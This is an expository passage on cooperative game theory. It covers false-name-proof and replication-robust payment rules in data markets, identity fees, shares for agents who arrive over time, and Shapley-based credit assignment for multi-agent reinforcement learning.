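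To prevent this, Yokoo and colleagues propose the anonymity-proof core. The organizer announces in advance how it would divide the value of every possible set of reported skills. Each division must be in the core of the game between the reported skills, and hiding must never pay. If $\pi(s, S)$ is the payment for skill $s$ when the reported skills are $S$, an agent with skills $H$ must not gain by reporting only a part $H'$ of them, whatever skills $R$ the others report:

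$$\sum_{s \in H'} \pi(s, H' \cup R) \;\le\; \sum_{s \in H} \pi(s, H \cup R)$$

In the example, the core gives all 100 to skill a when all three skills are present, just as it gave A1 everything in the same game between agents. An agent with b and c therefore gets nothing. So b must also get nothing when only a and b are present, or the agent with both b and c would gain by hiding c. This is harsh on an agent who has only b, because b is as necessary as a when c is absent.

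The anonymity-proof core can also be empty. This happens if some set of skills has no core division. With four or more skills, it can happen even if every set has one, because the divisions for different sets must also be compatible. Yokoo and colleagues therefore define a version that lets groups get less than they could produce alone, by the smallest amount that makes a solution possible. That version always exists, but the organizer may have to work out a division for every set of skills, and 20 skills form more than a million sets.

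*Anonymity-proof Shapley Value* (Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) gives up the core but keeps budget balance and protection against hiding. These two requirements already conflict with the null-agent condition. Suppose there are four skills, a, b, c and d. Together, a and b can produce 100, and so can c and d, any three skills, or all four. If one agent has a, b and c, and another has d, the first agent could hide c. Then d would add nothing and get nothing, so a and b would get the full 100. To make hiding unprofitable, the rule must pay the first agent at least 100 for all three skills, which leaves nothing for d. The same argument applies to each of the other skills, so none of the four can get anything when all are present, although there is 100 to divide.

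Ohta and colleagues weaken the condition so that a skill is sure to get nothing only if it adds nothing to any set on the organizer's full list $T$. They have to weaken symmetry and additivity in a similar way. They also require that when some skills are missing, the payments for the remaining ones grow by as small a factor as possible. Only one rule satisfies all of these conditions and budget balance. It computes Shapley values $\varphi_s(T)$ for the full list and uses them as fixed weights:

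$$\pi(s, S) = v(S)\,\frac{\varphi_s(T)}{\sum_{t \in S} \varphi_t(T)}$$

In the example with three skills, the weights are 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7. If the agents report only a and b, these skills get 80 and 20. An agent with b and c now gets 33.3 if it reports both and 20 if it hides c. In general, hiding a skill can't increase the total value or the agent's fraction of it.

The rule pays out the full value but can divide it unfairly. Skills a and b are equally necessary when nobody reports c, but a gets four times as much. This is true even if nobody has c, because the list only has to include every skill that someone might have. An organizer can therefore lower b's pay by adding an imaginary substitute for b to the list. A useless skill can also get a share. In the game with four skills, all weights are equal, so if the agents report a, b and d, d gets 33.3 despite adding nothing to the other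 two.

Ohta and colleagues found that, in random games with 3 to 12 skills, the rule assigns on average about 10% of the value to different skills than the ordinary Shapley value does. That difference seems acceptable when the organizer can list every skill. But the method assumes that skills can't be copied, which is false for anything digital.

### Copying

Suppose A and B have the same data, and either copy is enough to earn the 100. Each gets 50. If A enters its data twice under different names, each of the three names gets 33.3, and A's total rises to 66.7. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses this example to argue that Shapley's conditions aren't enough for goods that anyone can replicate for free.

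To see when copying pays, give every name a random arrival time between 0 and 1. Only the first of A's copies to arrive adds anything. Let $g(t)$ be what A's data adds on average if each of the other agents is present with probability $t$. With $m$ copies, A's total Shapley payment is

$$\int_0^1 m(1-t)^{m-1}\, g(t)\,dt$$

When A submits more copies of its data, the first copy arrives earlier, on average, in a random ordering of the agents. Copying therefore raises A's total payment if the data is worth more when few others are present, and lowers it if the data is worth more when many are. For instance, if A and B are both necessary, a second copy lowers A's total from 50 to 33.3. An agent gains by copying a contribution that overlaps with the others', or by splitting one that complements theirs into parts that are all necessary.

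Overlap is common in training data, since more data usually helps less as a dataset grows. In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study games in which no agent's marginal contribution ever rises as the coalition grows. They prove that an additional copy never lowers the copier's total Shapley payment, and that this total approaches the value of the copier's data alone as the number of copies grows. Under the Banzhaf value, if there are $m$ copies including the original, each adds something only when the other $m-1$ are absent, so the total is $m/2^{m-1}$ times the original payment. One extra copy therefore leaves the total unchanged, and further copies lower it.

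In the paper's example, an agent adds 3 when it is alone, 2 on average when it joins one other agent, and 1 when it joins two others. The paper compares using one name with using two, and the table extends that comparison.

| Names with the same data | Total under the Shapley value | Total under the Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
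| 10 | 2.82 | 0.04 |

Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value" that gives less weight to small coalitions, where a copier gains most. In their experiments with forest data and two image collections, copying raised the copier's share of total payments under the ordinary Shapley value but not under the Banzhaf value or the Robust Shapley value.

Both alternatives can leave part of a fixed budget unpaid, so neither is a complete solution. When A and B have the same data and A enters twice, each of the three names has a Banzhaf value of 25. A's total stays at 50, but B's payment falls from 50 to 25, leaving 25 unpaid. If the organizer scales the payments up to total 100, A gets 66.7 again.

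Other early proposals kept the Shapley value but changed the payments or the value function. *A Marketplace for Data* reduces a seller's payment exponentially as their data becomes more similar to other sellers' data. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) argues that this also penalizes sellers whose data is similar by chance, and that the payments no longer add up to the budget. For example, if each identical entry halves the payment, A and B get only 25 each even though neither copied anything. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) changes the value function so that copies bring no gain. In a test with one honest party and one that entered its data up to five times, the two parties' totals stayed equal.

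*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* sets a stricter requirement, that copying must leave all rewards unchanged, because a spiteful agent might copy just to hurt others. The Banzhaf value doesn't meet this requirement, as B's loss shows. The paper proves that the Shapley value meets it in one kind of regression market if the value function measures the effect of intervening on a feature instead of relying on observed correlations.

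### Clustering copies before paying

Burnat and Davidson try to identify copies and treat them as one contribution. Their method works as follows.

1. Compare the submitted items and link any two that appear to be versions of the same thing. The evidence might be matching file hashes, similar content, license data or a record of where the items came from.
2. Put items in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them.
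3. Reduce each cluster to a representative, for instance by deleting exact duplicates or by capping the cluster's total weight in training. Otherwise ten copies of an example could still pull the model toward it.
4. Compute a semivalue, such as the Shapley or Banzhaf value, with the clusters as agents. The value of a set of clusters is the performance of a model trained on their representatives.
5. Divide each cluster's payment among the names that submitted its items.

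Suppose A and B have different datasets, worth 60 each alone and 100 together. Each gets a Shapley payment of 50. If A enters its dataset twice under two names, its total Shapley payment rises to 53.3. Under the cluster method, A's two copies form one cluster, which gets 50 for the two names to share.

The last step, dividing each cluster's value equally among its names, can undo this protection. If A and B have the same data, all three entries form one cluster worth 100, and A's two names receive 66.7, just as they would without clusters. Burnat and Davidson point out that the organizer sees the same thing whether three identical entries come from one owner or from three. Equal division is safe only if no cluster contains entries from different owners, or if the manipulation doesn't change the number of names in the cluster.

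They prove that an agent gains exactly nothing if two conditions hold.

- The manipulation leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged.
- In every cluster, the agent's names together get the same fraction of the payment that the agent would have received under one name.

When these conditions fail, the gain still has an upper limit:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \text{leakage} + \text{escaped value} + \text{drift} + 2K\eta$$

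Leakage is the value the agent's names gain by receiving a different fraction of its original clusters. Escaped value is the full value of any new clusters that contain the agent's items, such as copies that the evidence did not link. Drift is the change in value of the agent's original clusters. The last term accounts for estimation error, with $K$ the number of clusters after the manipulation and $\eta$ the largest error for any of them.

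This limit can be far above the real gain. Suppose A, in the example with different datasets, alters its copy just enough to prevent a link. Its two clusters are then worth 26.7 each. The escaped value is 26.7 and the drift is 23.3 (50 − 26.7), so the limit is 50, but A gains only 3.3. The limit is too high because the formula adds the drift even though A's original cluster lost value. The limit is therefore more useful for locating a weakness than for predicting how much an agent can gain.

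### How well clustering works

Burnat and Davidson tested the method in the simulated data market described earlier, averaging over 50 runs. The table shows the attacker's total payment as a multiple of its honest payment. In both copying attacks, the attacker used two accounts.

| Attack | Shapley value, by name | Clusters based on similarity | Clusters based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
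| Exact copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near copies | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Clean split between three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Clustering by similarity removed the whole gain from copying but had no effect on the gain from clean splits, in which the accounts hold different parts of one dataset. Only clustering by true ownership prevented a gain from clean splits.

The results depend heavily on how similar two items must be before the method links them. On a scale where 1 means that two items point in exactly the same direction, a threshold of 0.95 reduced the gain from near copies to 0.96, but a threshold of 0.85 reduced it only to 1.25. For clean splits, the lower threshold produced a gain of 1.84, which was worse than no protection, because it linked unrelated sellers and let the attacker collect part of those sellers' payments through the extra names.

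Wrong links did much more harm than missing ones. Starting from the true clusters, Burnat and Davidson removed 40% of the correct links, which raised the gain from near copies from 0.96 to 1.13. Wrongly linking 40% of the unrelated pairs raised it to 2.46, above the 1.71 found without any clustering. These figures assume equal division within clusters. In a related test with 20% wrong links, dividing according to the number of distinct items each name supplied reduced the gain from 1.80 to 1.38.

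They also tested near copies of photographs and news articles, with four sellers of 50 examples each. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the attacker's gain was 1.07 for the photographs and 1.72 for the articles. Clustering reduced both to 1.00, but only with thresholds of 0.90 and above for photographs and 0.90 and below for articles. For articles, thresholds of 0.95 and above gave a gain of 1.78. The same amount of noise changed an article's numerical representation much more than a photograph's, so a strict threshold missed the altered articles.

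An organizer therefore has to choose the threshold for each kind of data. Burnat and Davidson propose a way to predict a safe range and tested it on a new image collection. The predicted range started at 0.78, and the gain was 1.70 at a threshold of 0.75 and 1.00 from 0.80 upward. Near copies also gained nothing in this collection under the ordinary Shapley value, so the test shows that the prediction avoids harmful thresholds, but not that it stops a profitable attack. The attacks in the test added random noise to the numerical representations, whereas someone who rewrites articles by hand could keep changing them until the links disappear.

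### What clean splits leave behind

If A puts half of its photographs in one account and half in another, no item in one account needs to resemble an item in the other. Two independent sellers could have submitted the same two sets of files. Better similarity measures can't detect the split, because the files don't show that both accounts belong to A.

One response is to make a seller's share independent of how it divides its data among accounts. In the experiments, splitting an account created new agents because each account's examples were treated as one unit. Burnat and Davidson suggest combining their method with the Faithful Group Shapley Value, by first clustering copies and then paying each seller the sum of its clusters' Shapley values. Moving a cluster to another of the seller's accounts then doesn't change the seller's total payment. But this requires small units that don't depend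 on accounts, and valuing them can take a lot of computation if most items are unique.

The other response is to find out who owns the accounts. Shared payment details, similar behavior, a common license or checks of official documents may link them. Collecting this evidence reduces privacy, and the evidence can be wrong. Wrong links again shift money between honest sellers. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) reviews the alternatives and cites John Douceur's 2002 result that, without a central authority, a distributed system can't in general prevent one party from presenting several identities. Some systems look for clusters of accounts with few trusted connections to everyone else. Others hold events where people have to appear in person to get an identity.

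### Charging for names

Many systems simply make names costly. In a unanimity game with $n$ agents and a budget $B$, an agent that already has $k$ names gains

$$\frac{(n-1)\,B}{(n+k-1)(n+k)}$$

from one more under the Shapley value. This falls as $k$ grows, so, as Burnat and Davidson note, any positive fee per name eventually makes another name unprofitable. But a small fee allows many names. With two agents and a budget of 100, a fee of 1 stops an agent only after nine names, which get 90 between them if the other agent has one.

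The fee must be at least $(n-1)B/\bigl(n(n+1)\bigr)$ to deter an agent from adding even a second name. With ten agents and a budget of 100, that is 8.2. Honest agents get 10 each, so they keep 1.8 if they pay the same fee for their only name. An organizer who doesn't know the number of agents has to charge 16.7, the highest fee needed for any number of agents, which occurs with two or three. If there are six agents, that fee equals each honest agent's entire share.

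Fees can also waste much of the budget without deterring anyone. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which all names share a reward of 10 equally and each name costs 0.1. If there are three other names, an agent nets 2.4 with one name, 3.8 with two, and 6.8 with 14, which is its best choice. If four agents all reason this way, they can end up with 19 names each, and none of them can then do better by changing its own number. Each gets 2.5 and pays 1.9, so together they spend 7.6 of the 10 on names.

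Mazorra Roig and Della Penna instead study rules that reduce the total reward as more names appear. A uniform fee doesn't remove the need to reduce the reward, because agents care only about what they keep after paying the fee. The earlier bound for necessary agents therefore applies to payments after fees. If a rule deters false names however many agents there are, ten necessary agents can keep at most about 2% of the budget.

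A charge works much better if the second name costs more than the first. An identity document comes close to this, because most people already have one and would find it hard to get another. With many other common requirements, each additional name costs less than the first. Suppose a phone number costs 10 and can verify five accounts, and each account costs another 1 to set up. One account then costs an honest agent 11, and five accounts cost 15. In the game with two necessary agents and a budget of 100, an agent who had to pay 11 for each name would create two. At the actual prices it creates five, and its share before costs is 83.3 instead of 66.7.

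An attacker can spread the cost of one resource over several names, which Maleki and colleagues call identity amortization. If a resource costs $K$ and supports $m$ names, and each name has its own cost $c$, then $g$ names cost $K\lceil g/m \rceil + gc$ instead of $g(K+c)$. Using published prices for phone verification, they found that estimates based on one number per account overstate an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also studied Tor, an anonymity network run by volunteers, which raised the number of relays allowed per internet address from two to eight in 2023. In their model, this lowered the cost of one kind of attack by 8% to 72%, depending on how much an address costs relative to a relay.

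The preferred remedy is to limit how many names can share a resource, such as a phone number. A low enough limit removes the discount attackers get from sharing, and someone with only one name pays the same as before. Raising the price of phone numbers would instead add more to the cost per name for honest people than for attackers, who spread the cost of each number over several names.

### When false names do little harm

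Preventing false names can be worse than allowing them. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2023) considers people who share the cost of something that only those who pay can use. The Shapley value mechanism finds the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost. Suppose the cost is 100, and A, B and C value access at 101, 30 and 30. If they all bid honestly, only A gets access, and A pays 100. If A instead bids 25 under each of two names, all four names are willing to pay 25. A then pays 50 in total, and B and C get access for less than they value it, so all three are better off.

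Mazorra measures efficiency by adding the cost of the service to the value that excluded people would have gotten from it. Without false names, the Shapley value mechanism keeps this total to at most $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ times the minimum, which is 5.2 times for 100 people. Under some technical conditions, any deterministic mechanism that covers its costs, treats people alike and gives nobody a reason to lie or use false names has a worst case of at least $(n+1)/2$ times the minimum, or 50.5 times for 100 people. But the Shapley value mechanism's limit of 5.2 still holds when people use false names, provided they avoid any strategy that is never better and sometimes worse than another. An organizer who cares more about who gets access than about who pays may therefore do best to tolerate false names.

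## How are shares paid when agents join and leave over time?

An organizer has a prize pool of 100 for a joint project. A has contributed 3 units of work and B has contributed 2, so the organizer pays them 60 and 40. Then C joins and contributes 5. If the units add up, the correct shares are now 30, 20 and 50, but the organizer has already paid out the whole pool.

The organizer could ask A and B to return half of what they received, but this is hard to enforce once they have spent it. Otherwise, the organizer has to prepare for newcomers without knowing whether any will come.

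| What the organizer does | Nobody else joins | C contributes 5 | C contributes 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits for everyone, then pays | 60, 40 | 30, 20, 50 | 15, 10, 75 |
| Pays half now and keeps half in reserve | 60, 40 | 30, 20, 50 | 30, 20, 50 |
| Pays everything now | 60, 40 | 60, 40, 0 | 60, 40, 0 |

Waiting until everyone has joined before paying gives the correct shares in every case. But *Incentives for Early Arrival in Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that waiting is often unrealistic, and sometimes nobody can tell whether everyone has joined. A deadline solves this, but it excludes anyone who arrives later.

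A reserve works as long as newcomers' share of total contributions is no larger than the share of the budget held back. Holding back half the budget is enough if newcomers contribute no more in total than existing agents, and nine tenths is enough if they contribute up to nine times as much. So the organizer needs an upper limit on future contributions, and a very safe reserve is almost the same as waiting to pay.

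The organizer could also release the budget gradually. Suppose the project lasts ten months, the organizer pays out 10 a month, and A, B and C do 3, 2 and 5 units of work in each month they are there. If C joins after five months, A gets 45, B gets 30 and C gets 25. Nobody has to return anything, but C gets only a quarter of the budget for a third of the total work, because a unit of work earned 2 in the first five months and only 1 after C joined. Bitcoin's fixed reward per block has the same effect, since miners who join later share only the later rewards.

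Another option is to pay newcomers only out of the value they add. C's arrival adds nothing to a preset budget, so C gets nothing. If the group instead divides what it produces, C may add enough to be paid without reducing what A and B receive.

### When a newcomer lowers nobody's share

In the squared-mass game, A has a mass of 3 and gets 15, and B has a mass of 2 and gets 10. If C joins with a mass of 5, the Shapley shares become 30 for A, 20 for B and 50 for C, the same as in the prize pool. Unlike in the prize pool, the organizer can pay these shares, because C's arrival raises the total from 25 to 100. The extra 75 covers another 15 for A, another 10 for B and 50 for C.

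Sprumont (1990), in *Population monotonic allocation schemes for cooperative games with transferable utility*, studied when this is possible. A population monotonic scheme specifies a division for every coalition that might form, not just for the full group. As *On the Population Monotonicity of Independent Set Games* (2022) sets out, each division must pay out exactly what the coalition produces, and nobody's share may fall when the coalition grows. If $x_i(S)$ is agent $i$'s share in coalition $S$, this means

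$$\sum_{i \in S} x_i(S) = v(S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_i(S) \le x_i(T) \quad \text{whenever } i \in S \subseteq T$$

The Shapley value gives such a scheme in every convex game. Suppose a newcomer is inserted into an order of the agents already present. If the newcomer comes after agent $i$, then $i$'s marginal contribution doesn't change. If the newcomer comes before $i$, then $i$ joins a larger coalition and, because the game is convex, adds at least as much as before. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all orders, so it can't fall when the newcomer joins.

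Some other well-known rules lack this property. Sonmez (2014) shows in *Population-Monotonicity of the Nucleolus on a Class of Public Good Problems* that the nucleolus, which makes the most dissatisfied coalitions as well off as possible, can lower an agent's share when another agent joins a convex game. *Encouraging the grand coalition in convex cooperative games* (2007) gives a similar example for the τ-value.

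When contributions overlap, the Shapley value can also lower an existing agent's share when another joins. In the first example, where the pairs produce 7, 6 and 5 and all three agents produce 10, C's arrival lowers B's share from 3.5 to 3.33. The final shares of 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83 are still in the core, because every pair gets at least what it could produce. *Weighted Average-convexity and Cooperative Games* (2022) discusses average convexity, a condition weaker than convexity that puts the Shapley value in the core, but as the example shows, being in the core isn't enough to prevent such losses.

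A division that works in this game gives A 4, B 3 and C 2 as soon as each has a partner. Any pair's payments then add up to exactly what the pair produces. When all three are present, 1 is left over, and they can split it equally. Sprumont proved that three agents can always find a monotonic scheme if every coalition has a division in its own core.

With four agents this is no longer true. Suppose two agents own a left glove each, two own a right glove each, and a pair of gloves sells for 1. In a group with one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove could earn 1 with either partner alone. A monotonic scheme must therefore give each such pair at least 1 in total. The group earns only 1, so the owner of the left glove must get all of it. Each of the four agents has the scarce glove in some group of three, so each must get at least 1 when all four are present. That requires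 at least 4 in total, but their two pairs sell for only 2.

Izquierdo, Montes and Rafels report in *Population Lorenz-Monotonic Allocation Schemes for TU-games* that Sprumont proved the same for every market with at least two buyers and two sellers where every buyer could gain from trading with every seller. An organizer in such a market can't promise shares that depend only on who is present and never fall.

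### Paying each arrival at once

Shares can also depend on the order of arrival. In the glove market, the organizer could pay each newcomer what it adds, and nobody would have to return anything. But agents can often choose when to arrive, and these payments may give them a reason to wait.

Ge and colleagues study this problem in what they call online cooperative games. Agents arrive one by one, and the organizer immediately divides each increase in value among those present, in payments that are final. The organizer knows what every coalition of the agents present could produce, but nothing about those yet to arrive. In these games, adding an agent never reduces the total value.

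In Ge and colleagues' example, working alone, A produces 3, B produces 2 and C produces 1. A and B together produce 4, A and C produce 5, B and C produce 3, and all three produce 6.

Suppose the organizer recomputes the Shapley value after each arrival. If A comes first, it gets 3. When B arrives, the shares become 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B. B's share is the average of the 2 it could have produced alone and the 1 it adds to A's 3. A would then have to return 0.5. If C arrives next, A's share rises back to 3. But A can't know that C will come, and the organizer can't take back the 0.5 in the meantime.

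Paying marginal contributions avoids this problem, but agents may wait for each other to join first. If A joins first and C second, A gets 3 and C gets 2. If C joins first, C gets 1 and A gets 4. Each gets 1 more by joining second.

Ge and colleagues therefore look for rules that achieve three aims.

- Pay never falls: no agent loses anything it has already received when others arrive.
- Delay never pays: if the others arrive in the same order, an agent can't get more by arriving later.
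- Shapley value on average: if all orders of arrival are equally likely, each agent's expected pay is its Shapley value.

Without the requirement about averages, the organizer could simply give everything to the first agent, even one that contributes nothing.

Each of the simple rules achieves all three aims in some games. Paying marginal contributions does so exactly when no agent adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one. Recomputing the Shapley value does so in convex games, where no agent adds less to a larger coalition. Many projects involve both kinds of interaction. In the example, A adds less when B is present and more when C is.

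### Rewarding the first critical agent

Ge and colleagues propose a rule for games in which every coalition is worth either 0 or a fixed amount, say 100. When an arrival raises the value from 0 to 100, any agent present without whom the value would still be 0 is critical. The rule gives the whole 100 to the critical agent who arrived earliest.

In a unanimity game, the agents produce value only once all of them have joined, so every agent is critical. A rule that rewards the first critical agent therefore pays the full value to the first agent to arrive, once the last one has joined. If each agent were instead paid its marginal contribution on arrival, the last agent would get everything, so everyone would want to arrive last.

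On average, each agent receives the same pay under the new rule as under marginal contributions. In any order, the last critical agent is the one whose arrival produces the 100, so it receives the 100 under marginal contributions. If it swaps places with the first critical agent, the same agents are present when the 100 appears, so the same agents are critical. The agent that was last is now first, so it receives the 100 under the new rule. The swap matches the orders one to one, so the two averages are equal, and both are the agent's Shapley value.

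Earlier pay never falls either, because the rule makes only one payment. But in some games, an agent can gain by waiting. Suppose A needs either B or C to produce the 100, as in the earlier discussion of groups.

| Order of arrival | Critical agents | Marginal contributions pay | First-critical rule pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A, B | B | A |
| A, C, B | A, C | C | A |
| B, A, C | A, B | A | B |
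| C, A, B | A, C | A | C |
| B, C, A | A | A | A |
| C, B, A | A | A | A |

If A arrives right after B, B gets the 100. If A waits until C has also arrived, neither B nor C is critical any more, so A gets the 100.

No other rule can achieve all three aims in this game. When only A and one partner have arrived, the organizer must pay out the whole 100 without knowing whether anyone else will come. A's payment must therefore average 50, its Shapley value in the two-agent game, over the two orders in which the pair could have arrived. A third agent adds nothing and doesn't change these payments, so A averages 50 over the four orders in which it isn't last. To average its Shapley value of 66.7 over all six orders, A must receive 100 whenever it comes last. So in at least one order, A gains by waiting.

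Ge and colleagues prove that this problem arises in a game with values of 0 and 100 exactly when some agent produces nothing alone but can be the only critical member of a coalition. In every other such game, their rule achieves all three aims. Of the eight such games with three agents, counting games that differ only in the agents' labels as one, only the game in the table has no solution.

For games with more than two possible values, the method divides the value into layers. In the example where all three agents produce 6, there are six layers worth 1 each. A coalition earns the first layer if its value is at least 1, the second if its value is at least 2, and so on. The organizer can work out the layers as agents arrive and apply the first-critical rule to each layer.

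| Order of arrival | Marginal contributions: A, B, C | First-critical rule by layers: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3, 1, 2 | 6, 0, 0 |
| A, C, B | 3, 1, 2 | 6, 0, 0 |
| B, A, C | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 4, 0 |
| B, C, A | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 4, 1 |
| C, A, B | 4, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 4 |
| C, B, A | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 4 |
| Average | 3, 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |

Nobody can gain by waiting under the layered rule. If B comes before C, for example, A gets 6 by arriving first, 2 by arriving second and 1 by arriving last. The fourth layer is the unsolvable game from above, but A gains less there by waiting than it loses in the other layers.

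The layered rule does not always achieve all three aims. Suppose each agent produces 1 alone, A and B also produce only 1 together, and any group of C and at least one other agent produces 2. Paying marginal contributions achieves all three aims here, because C always adds 1. But under the layered rule, if A comes first, C gets nothing by arriving second and 1 by waiting until B is there too. Dividing the game into layers differently would solve this problem, but it requires information about agents who haven't arrived. Ge and colleagues leave open which games with more than two values have a solution.

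### More even payments

Rewarding early arrival can make pay very uneven. If A comes first in the example, it gets all 6, although B and C could produce 3 without it. The average over all orders does little to help B and C, because the agents arrive in only one order.

*Fair Incentives for Early Arrival in 0-1 Cooperative Games* (Ge, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) tries to divide the value among all the critical agents. Equal division doesn't work because an agent can get a larger share by arriving later. Suppose A and B need either C or D to produce the 100. If the agents arrive in the order C, A, B, D, the first three are critical and would get 33.3 each. If B waits until D has arrived, C is no longer critical, and B would get 50.

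Their rule removes this incentive by paying B as if it had arrived earlier. It moves the last critical agent forward until the agent just ahead of it is also critical, then calculates its share from that order. When the order is C, A, D, B, the rule moves B ahead of D, so B still gets 33.3 and A gets the remaining 66.7. The rule achieves the original three aims wherever the first-critical rule does. Among rules that never pay an agent less than an interchangeable one that arrived later, it also maximizes the smallest payment to any critical agent.

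*Participation Incentives in Online Cooperative Games* (Aziz, Guo and Sun, 2025) drops the requirement about Shapley averages. It keeps the conditions that an agent's pay never falls and that agents never gain by delaying, and it adds two more. The first is a stronger incentive to stay, under which agents can gain by staying rather than merely avoid a loss. The second is an incentive to participate, under which agents who contribute get a positive share.

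A natural candidate is equal sharing among contributors. When an arrival raises the value, the organizer divides the increase equally among the agents present who add value to at least one coalition of those present. If A needs B or C to produce 100, A gets 50 when it arrives first or second and 33.3 when it arrives last, so it has no reason to wait. The rule can avoid the impossibility result because A's average over all six arrival orders is 44.4, well below its Shapley value of 66.7.

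The same argument works in any game where more agents never produce less. If an agent lets someone else go first, the two together still add the same amount. But the agent loses its share of what the other adds, and it doesn't get a larger fraction of the rest.

The difficulty is finding out who contributes. Suppose any 11 of 20 agents can produce 1, and 10 or fewer can't. Another agent, D, might be useless, or might enable one particular group of 10 to produce 1. There are 184,756 groups of 10, and D looks useless until the organizer tries D with the right one. Aziz and colleagues prove that the number of coalitions the organizer has to check for equal sharing grows exponentially with the number of agents. Dividing each increase among everyone present would be much easier, but it would pay agents who contribute nothing.

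Aziz and colleagues therefore replace the equal parts with weights that are easier to compute. Their weighted rules satisfy all four conditions and require the values of only about $n^2$ coalitions, or around 400 for 20 agents. They also adapt their rules so that every agent gets at least what it could produce alone, provided that separate groups always produce at least as much together as they do apart. Without this restriction, no rule could guarantee every agent that much. For example, if A and B can each produce 1 alone but only 1 together, there isn't enough to give each of them 1.

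### Choosing which group to join

A newcomer may also have a choice of groups. In *Coalitions on the Fly in Cooperative Games* (Zhang, Saha and colleagues, 2025), each arriving agent joins an existing group or starts a new one, whichever pays more at that moment. Agents can't switch later, so choices that look good early on can lead to a poor set of groups.

Suppose every group produces a value between 1 and 12. If payments are final, no rule can guarantee more than a quarter of the total value that the best set of groups would produce. In general, the limit is three times the smallest possible value divided by the largest, as long as the largest is at least three times the smallest. Zhang and colleagues construct a rule that guarantees a quarter in the 1-to-12 example, based on paying marginal contributions above a certain threshold.

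Letting the organizer revise earlier payments doesn't raise this limit if the organizer can't predict arrivals and must pay every agent at least what it could produce alone. So the loss doesn't seem to come mainly from payments being final. The agents choose badly because they don't know who will come next.

### Sharing costs

When agents share a cost instead of a gain, the three aims are compatible whenever adding agents never lowers the total cost. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 mechanism that achieves all three. The aims are reversed for costs, so an agent's charge must never rise when others arrive, and waiting must not lower it.

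Costs are easier to divide, as the example of a bridge shows. A lives on one side of a river, and B and C live on the other. Once there are users on both sides, they need a bridge, which costs 100. This has the same structure as the game in which A needs B or C, so the Shapley value again assigns 66.7 to A and 16.7 each to B and C.

The following rule works.

- If A arrives last, it pays the whole 100.
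- Otherwise, A pays 50, and the first person from the other side pays 50.
- If the second person from the other side arrives after the bridge exists, that person pays the first one 25.

A pays 50 in four of the six orders and 100 in the other two, an average of 66.7. B and C each pay 25 in four orders and nothing in the other two, an average of 16.7. Charges never rise, and no agent can pay less by waiting.

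Sharing a cost discourages delay, because A has to pay the most if it comes last. When the agents shared a gain, A had to get its largest payment for coming last, which rewarded delay. Refunds also discourage delay when agents share a cost. B can't avoid paying for the bridge by letting C go first, because B would then have to refund part of C's charge. When agents share a gain, a newcomer can hand over only the value it adds.

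### Departures and changing teams

Online cooperative games don't include departures. In the squared-mass example, C gets 50 for raising the group's value from 25 to 100. If C then leaves with its mass, the value falls back to 25. Unless the group sold its product before C left, it has paid out 100 and has only 25.

Dividing value as the group earns it avoids this problem. If the group earns 100 a month with C and 25 without, A's monthly pay falls from 30 to 15 when C leaves, and nobody has to return anything. Each month has a fixed list of agents, so the ordinary Shapley value applies. But if an engineer leaves behind software that the group still uses, the organizer has to decide whether each month's list includes only the people present or everyone whose work is still in use.

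A related problem arises when teams of artificial agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error. The team often gets a single reward, and the training method has to estimate how much of it each agent is responsible for. In *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study teams whose members change from one round of training to the next. The researchers control and train some of the agents, while others come from outside and may behave in unfamiliar ways.

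One approach treats the team's expected future reward in every situation as the value of a cooperative game and divides it into dividends, one for each coalition. The dividends of coalitions containing only controlled agents represent internal cooperation, and the rest represent teamwork with outsiders. In the game where A, B and C produce 6 together, suppose C is the outsider. The dividends of A, B and the pair AB are 3, 2 and −1, which add up to 4. The remaining 2 comes from coalitions that include C. A training method that ignores this part treats A and B as the whole team, so A and B may not learn to work with different partners.

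Computing the Shapley value directly in every situation would take too long, so Wang and colleagues instead turn the Shapley axioms into constraints on how each agent learns to predict its own part of the future reward.

Budget balance determines the reward that each agent learns from. If $R_t$ is the team's reward at time $t$ and $V_j(s_t)$ is agent $j$'s predicted part of the future reward in situation $s_t$, agent $i$ learns from

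$$R_t - \sum_{j \ne i} \bigl[V_j(s_t) - \gamma V_j(s_{t+1})\bigr]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the team earns 10, the only teammate's predicted part falls from 30 to 24, and there is no discount. The teammate then accounts for 6 of the 10, and agent $i$ learns from the other 4.

Linearity, which extends additivity to weighted sums, leads to a standard training method that combines predictions over different numbers of steps. A three-step prediction uses the next three rewards and an estimate of all later ones. Wang and colleagues match larger coalitions with longer predictions because, under their assumptions, increasing either one makes the estimates noisier or leaves the noise unchanged. This argument is much looser than Shapley's, since the size of a coalition has no obvious connection to a number of time steps. Symmetry constrains the form of the agents' prediction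 functions.

Wang and colleagues call a training method that enforces all these axioms a Shapley Machine. They also define a Banzhaf Machine, which drops budget balance. Dropping it is less of a problem here than with a prize pool, because the method uses the numbers only to guide learning and nobody has to pay them out.

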